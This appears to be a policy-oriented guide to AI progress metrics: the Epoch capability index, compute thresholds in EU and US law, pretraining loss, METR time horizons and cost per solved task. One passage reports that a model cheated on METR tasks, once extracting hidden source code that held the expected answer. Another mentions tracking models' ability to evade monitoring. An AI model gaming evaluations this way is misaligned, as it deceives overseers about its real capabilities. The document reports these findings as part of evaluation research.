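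A little evidence counts against the view that companies simply buy progress one field at a time. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, and it seems unlikely that any developer trained them on it. When Epoch asks models to build large programs from scratch, they also do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. However, models that repeatedly play a long strategy board game have so far shown little or no sign of learning from experience, even though the index has kept rising.

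AI models probably have some general ability that carries over to new problems that resemble old ones in form, such as puzzles and programs with checkable answers. How far it carries over to laboratory work or negotiation is unknown. Because the ability may be broad, it would be prudent for a minister responsible for security to treat a jump in the index as a reason to test for dangerous skills that nobody has measured yet. A flat index is no reassurance about those skills, since the ability may instead be narrow.

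### Explaining "points per year" to a minister

Someone who doesn't know the scale can't interpret "AI is improving by 14 points a year," and a point has no simple definition. For example, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of a right answer by about two on WeirdML and by about eight on ARC-AGI.

Converting points into a more familiar measure can also mislead. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean that models could handle tasks about seven times as long every year. As with the chess ratings, the two figures give very different impressions of the same progress. The conversion is also out of date, because the tasks METR used are now too easy to measure the best models. Ho and colleagues also converted their scores into training compute, and estimated that the compute needed for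 a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

Comparing periods works much better because the arbitrary units cancel out. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a gain of 24 points in 29 months. Fable 5.2 added another 24 points in the next 15 months. An adviser can tell a minister that the best models recently gained as much on standard tests in 15 months as they had previously gained in 29. The adviser doesn't have to explain the scale, though the words "on standard tests" are necessary.

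Gaps between developers are easiest to explain in months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026. An OpenAI model had been the first to pass that level, in March, which puts Moonshot about four months behind. Given the published range for Kimi K3's score, the lag could be about three to seven months. The true gap may be larger for developers that tune their models to the tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others.

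## Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute measures how much calculation went into making a model, while benchmarks and indices describe the finished model. Lawmakers like training compute partly because it is available earlier than any test score, but it has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

### Counting operations

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. The abbreviations (FLOP, FLOPS, FLOP/s) look alike, so it helps to check which quantity a source means.

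For language models, the usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP).

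Someone who knows the hardware can also check the figure using the number of chips and how long they ran. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that. Ten thousand of these chips would finish the 70-billion-parameter model in about 18 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 of them a month. A run that size is hard to hide because it needs a very large building and a lot of electricity.

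For the many recent models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active ones. It also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count, because the model generates many attempts at each task and then learns from them.

### The legal thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" model by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed this threshold or will cross it, and must then assess and reduce the risks. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also place models below the threshold in this category.

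California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model above that threshold, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. The American threshold is ten times as high as 10²⁵, although the two numbers look almost the same on a slide. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would fall below both thresholds.

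Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and training time. The thresholds are also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute will generally end up with a less capable model. But they recommend compute only as a first filter. Models that cross the threshold should get closer scrutiny, including tests of what they can do, and compute alone should not determine which precautions a developer has to take.

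Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter of this kind, because the tests will show that the flagged model is harmless. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then the law may not require anyone to test it.

However, the false alarms may become numerous. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models. The paper's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. But a moving threshold could exempt a model just as dangerous as one it covered two years earlier, merely because other models have grown.

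### Less compute for the same ability

When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a more capable model. In a 2025 article written with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI raised three objections to relying on that relationship.

A threshold based on total training FLOP counts all operations equally, but some add much more ability than others. Epoch's example is OpenAI's o1, which it believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. That training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. With the extra training and more time to reason before answering, the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, and on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch thinks the same compute would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had used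 it for more pretraining.

Epoch also objects that the total omits some of the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Rules typically count only the student's training, so a student could stay under a threshold even if much of its ability came from a teacher far above it. Developers also use compute to generate artificial training text and to build the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate the text, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, did not.

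The remaining objection to training compute is that it leaves out tools and test-time compute, which also affect what a model can do in use. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model much better at programming by connecting it to software tools, with no further training.

All three problems make the total understate what a system can do, and so do better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A fixed threshold can therefore capture a growing number of ordinary models as budgets rise and miss increasingly capable ones as methods improve.

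Anthropic provided evidence of the second problem in December 2026, when Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, most of those models were below the California threshold, though they may have been well above the European one. A reply notes that Kaplan wrote only "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

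Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. This also weakens forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds, because those forecasts have to rely on public estimates for companies that don't publish their own figures.

backslashN worries about the consequences for international agreements. Some proposals would let better training methods circulate freely and monitor only the clusters large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that compute no longer matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers need a great deal of it for the experiments that lead to better methods, none of which appears in the total for one model.

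Compute is still useful as a first filter. Epoch expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most. But a legislature that relies on a compute threshold should also have a way to regulate models that fall below it, as the EU does.

### Effective compute

Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency to calculate effective compute. This is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same model using the methods of a chosen base year.

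Epoch estimated that pretraining compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. At 4.5, and with the sixfold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year, or almost 20,000-fold in three years. That result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which Ho wrote earlier with other colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

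| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (low end, 2024 study) | 8 times | 530 times |
| 2.8 times (best estimate, 2024 study) | 13 times | 2,000 times |
| 5.3 times (high end, 2024 study) | 24 times | 14,000 times |
| 6 times (later estimate) | 27 times | 20,000 times |

The table holds physical compute growth at 4.5 times a year throughout, so the real uncertainty is larger than it shows. If a developer's training runs stopped growing, its effective compute would increase only 216-fold over three years, even with sixfold efficiency gains each year.

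Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without various improvements. They found that the gains from some of the most important improvements, above all the switch to the type of network that modern language models use, grow with compute. An efficiency figure measured on large models therefore overstates the benefit for small ones. Part of the apparent improvement in methods comes from using them at a larger scale.

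Some growth rates are impossible to sustain. Epoch reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, or 250- to 10,000-fold a year. If reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining compute, it would overtake pretraining within about four to seven months. After that, it could keep growing at that rate only if the company's whole training budget grew almost as fast. So even if the rate described the recent past fairly, it would have been a poor basis for a three-year plan.

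Even a reliable figure for effective compute wouldn't measure how much more capable the models had become. In a briefing, it is safer to give the two growth rates separately, with their ranges, and leave out their product.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss reflects some progress that training compute does not, because a better pretraining method reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

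To measure pretraining loss, a developer gives the model text that it has not trained on. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. The published figure is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

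Pretraining loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that ten times as much compute, used well, lowered loss by about 11%. A small difference in loss can therefore reflect a large difference in compute.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, gives OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5 and argues that developers should use loss as a common measure. Pachocki reasons that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, the quality of the predictions should be central to understanding progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking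 results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

These numbers mean little to a non-expert. If they were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40% and the later model about 47%. Nobody could tell from those percentages that one of the two models would do original mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar point, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectations for the 0.68–0.70 range therefore deserve some caution.

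### A sudden acceleration

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses in OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

A projection depends heavily on which of those two rates it uses. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new pace and more than three years at the old one. But the data cover only 13 models, and the steep part of the line covers less than a year.

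The test text is also unusual because it comes from OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code of that kind would predict it better but might be no better at predicting a legal contract. Mowshowitz also mentions that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are fewer but harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is just as good. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

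A change of tokens in 2024 could have hidden some earlier progress, but it wouldn't explain a sharp fall in 2026. The acceleration is therefore probably real, though its size is much less certain. Losses on several other kinds of text would help resolve this uncertainty.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining what loss does not measure. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects his examples, which compare losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

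| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models' scores differ by 10 points, but their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3, so ranking the OpenAI models by loss would have put the wrong one first.

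Loss can also obscure trends. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that period, reasoning models appeared and the pace of progress on the capability index roughly doubled. A minister who saw only the loss chart at the end of 2025 would have concluded that AI had almost stopped improving.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress occurs without any change in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the ECI rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. If it also held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect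 could be smaller, because companies that could no longer lower their loss would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

### Pacing development by loss

Pachocki proposes that developers cross each agreed limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a stated milestone. Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. He also calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

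One problem with using pretraining loss to measure progress is the gap between loss and ability. Another is that a company can change the figure by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues think that catching such gaming would take competent auditors who could read the training code and data. Even then, some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its loss no longer comparable with earlier figures.

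Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica mentions reinforcement learning's "own alignment challenges", meaning the difficulty of making a model pursue its developers' intended goals. So even a limit that achieved its aim might make models harder to control.

While companies waited, they could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak or be stolen, and that a company that abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable models despite the limit.

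Nevertheless, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal. They think the problem of comparing companies is fairly easy to solve, since a reasonable third party could test every model on the same text. They also think that even a temporary delay would gain time, and that companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one. Their support depends partly on their view that AI development should slow down now, so they are less troubled that nobody knows what level of loss is dangerous. A government that wants to intervene only at a particular level of danger would need to know which loss corresponds to it, and measuring loss can't show this.

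Kaplan instead proposes tracking several things together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data on them with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent, and a company couldn't satisfy all of them just by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But they are harder to define, and a company can't test whether a model evades a monitor until it has a working model.

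## Time horizon

Time horizon is the number of hours a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. Unlike a point on a capability index or a pretraining loss of 0.76, an hour has an everyday meaning, which makes the measure attractive for a briefing but also easy to misunderstand.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies the choice of task length by arguing that AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them, and METR found that the time an expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

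### From timed experts to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the method that METR introduced in January 2026, starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is the square root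 of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used a length supplied by an expert instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Each model attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, within a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then has a success rate for each task and fits an S-shaped curve to these rates. The curve treats every doubling of length as an equal step, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

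chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

A computer finds the horizon and slope that best fit the model's results. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variations on one exercise don't dominate the fit.

Suppose the fit gives a model a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the logarithm of the odds, so reaching 1.386 takes 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings. The task is then 2^2.31 = 4.96 times shorter, so the 80% horizon is 16 / 4.96, or about 3.2 hours.

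| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

Using the same curve, an enthusiast could cite the 50% horizon and say this model can do two days' work, while a sceptic could cite the 80% horizon and say it is dependable for only a morning's. The 50% figure doesn't determine the 80% figure, because the slope of the curve differs between models. With a slope of 1 per doubling, a model with the same 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours.

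Because one simple curve is fitted to tasks of very different lengths, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

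The method can't yet measure time horizons at very high reliability. The curve in the example would put the 99% horizon at just under five minutes, but METR doesn't publish such figures. In a post for METR on the measure's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that they would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

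### Common misreadings

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 working hours, or two ordinary workdays, not to how long a model can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Completing many short tasks does not give a model a longer horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

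A model may succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Managers therefore can't count on getting a correct answer by running the model a few more times, since that wouldn't help on the tasks it always failed.

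METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because its tasks require none of the earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with the project that most real work draws on. An employee who already knows the project might do equivalent work much faster.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to one of about 10 to 24 minutes on those tasks.

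Even within software, a firm can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon to AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when errors are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate, because the remaining failures may take people longer to sort out.

For the model in the example, you might accurately write, "On self-contained software tasks with checkable results, it succeeds about half the time at jobs that would take a skilled newcomer two working days." Without the opening phrase, a minister would probably think the sentence described office work in general.

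### How the first suite ran out of long tasks

METR's first time-horizon paper, in March 2025, used about 170 tasks and covered models going back to 2019. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year). The paper also suggested that doubling may have sped up in 2024 to every three to five months, but only six data points supported this.

The early tasks soon became too short. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an outside commentary, calls the faster trend since 2024 the most important news in that update. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 3.6 months.

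The new tasks did little to help METR measure longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task METR had tested.

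A handful of tasks could also change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the tasks were public, so a model might have seen them in training. When METR left those out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, though most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. A few public tasks in machine-learning research accounted for almost all of Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. On one of them, its success rate was 100%, compared with 0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the model is just good at this kind of work. Whatever the cause, if five or six tasks can take almost five hours off a horizon, it makes no sense for a briefing to rank two models whose horizons are 10% apart.

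In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This was the last model added to the chart in its old form. In June METR tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task.

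Later that month, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done, but counting them all as failures could understate its ability to solve the tasks without cheating.

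So for about half a year, the best-known chart of AI progress had no reliable new points at the top.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months (interval 2.1 to 4.9). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

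In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. Progress was close to the top of that range, although the tasks have changed since the forecast.

The interval around the doubling time is wider than it looks. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, but the interval runs from about 5.5-fold to more than 50-fold. Press reports put the doubling time on the earlier chart at about four months, well inside the new interval. The update is therefore good evidence that fast growth has continued, but not that it has sped up again.

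Time horizon has weaknesses that a headline figure doesn't show. Most of the human times for METR's new task suite are estimates, because few people will spend a week or more on a test task and METR would have to pay those who did. Models did worse on the more expensive tasks, and the token budget can change the trend.

The tests of judgment are at least as important as the new doubling time. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If models improve mainly at checkable work, a suite of only checkable tasks will overstate their progress on everything else.

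In one of the new tests, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, every model from a year earlier had scored "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, which understates the improvement, though the models are not yet good enough to save METR's researchers the work.

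Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had already included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, along with a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Only a few such tests exist so far, and their results don't translate into hours, so nobody can draw a trend line through them with much confidence. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

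OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google are many times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart.

A minister who wants to know whether AI could soon run a research programme should hear about the judgment tests as well as the doubling time. The doubling time alone would suggest that the length of the work is the only obstacle.

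### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, but these times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task listed at eight hours might really take two.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times are systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon shifts up or down by a factor of 2.3. A model with a published horizon of 16 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

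A constant error does not change the doubling time. If METR's experts are all twice as slow as the experts a reader has in mind, every horizon should be half as long, including those of the earliest models. This lowers the line on the chart without changing its slope.

Failed attempts are another source of error. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in four hours, and two give up after ten. METR would record four hours, although the failures suggest that the task is harder than that. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Noise in the task times biases horizons in the other direction. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some whose times are too high, and METR roughly estimates that correcting for noise would lower the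 best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. Suppose the horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the horizon rose only to 8 hours, which is three doublings, or one every 5.3 months. The same error would matter much less over the whole history of the chart. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so gaining or losing one changes the doubling time by only about 8%.

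The long-run trend is more trustworthy than any claim about the past year. A METR researcher acknowledges that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, and that a systematic error in the estimates used instead could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. The November 2026 suite relies even more on estimates.

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The chart would then understate how quickly horizons have grown. The available data can't test for this bias, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check.

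### Human time as a yardstick of difficulty

Even perfect timings would not settle whether human time is the right measure of how difficult a task is for AI. A task can take a person a long time for reasons that hardly affect a machine. A model can almost instantly read a long manual that would take an engineer an afternoon, but it may miss a misplaced button on a screen that a person would notice at a glance. If such mismatches are common, a longer horizon might only mean that a model got better at tasks that people happen to do slowly.

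Some evidence supports the objection. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and whether a model could do it. Pay should be a decent stand-in for hours of work, and METR's author says they don't know why the expected correlation didn't appear. GPT-5 also always solved some tasks and never solved others of nearly the same length, so something besides length affected whether it succeeded.

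*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* used METR's own data to test whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI models. It estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models, without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Human time was a good guide overall, but it made little difference between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one, whereas a 5-hour task was much harder than a 30-minute one, even though both are tenfold increases in time.

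A horizon that grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects a smaller improvement than the chart suggests. This doesn't much affect comparisons between today's best models, because their horizons are far above 30 minutes, where the relationship was close to a straight line. But equal distances on the chart don't always represent equal gains in ability, which is Lewis's complaint about measures of AI capability in general. The relationship also may not stay straight for tasks that take weeks, since none of the 228 tasks were that long.

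In reply to critics, METR's author defends a narrower claim than many readers take from the chart. Time horizon converts benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. It is imprecise for any single model, but horizons have grown so much that even imprecise values are enough to estimate the rate of improvement on software and research tasks. METR's 2025 paper also compared several trend shapes and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line.

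The reply is convincing about the rate of growth. The flat region makes progress easier on part of the curve, but it can't explain growth that continued well beyond 30 minutes. The reply is less convincing about what the hours mean. A month-long project usually involves colleagues, changing instructions and feedback from a manager, and METR's author concedes that its tasks at the time included no repeated interaction with a human. So it is unclear whether a model with a horizon of several years could replace someone on a project of that length, or would need the same supervision as the person it replaced. A board told about a "one-month AI" should ask which tasks were a month long and whether anyone actually spent a month doing them.

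## Cost per task

A time horizon describes the work a model can do but not what that work costs. Most firms would not use an AI for a two-day job if it cost more than two days of a person's wages, though a foreign intelligence service might pay anyway. People use "cost" for several different figures, and one can rise while another falls.

### From tokens to solved tasks

The price per token is easy to look up, but a buyer also needs to know how many tokens a task will take. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the drop in total cost at about a factor of three. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A chart of token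 prices would have shown a steep rise even though the task became much cheaper.

The cost per attempt covers all the tokens a model uses on a task, plus extras such as computer time for experiments. Dividing it by the chance of success gives the cost per solved task, which *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a standard way to compare models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
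| Cost of one attempt | $2 | $6 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 90% |
| Cost per solved task | $5 | $6.67 |
| Cost per solved task, with $10 of checking per attempt | $30 | $17.78 |
| One checked attempt, then a person ($75) if it fails | $57 | $23.50 |

Model A is cheaper if the cost of checking answers is left out. On average, its buyer has to check two and a half answers to get one good one. The models cost the same per good answer when each check costs $1.20, which pays for about half a minute of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Model A could therefore be the better buy for code that comes with automatic tests, but it is unlikely to be for legal advice, which an expert has to check.

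Dividing by the chance of success also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time. Erol and colleagues treat the cost of a task as infinite for a model that never solves it, and include a human expert as the alternative. The last row of the table similarly assumes that a person does every task the model fails. Compared with paying that person $75 per task to do all the work, model A saves $18 a task and model B saves $51.50. Comparisons with human cost are only fair if they include the cost of redoing failed tasks, as some comparisons in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, do.

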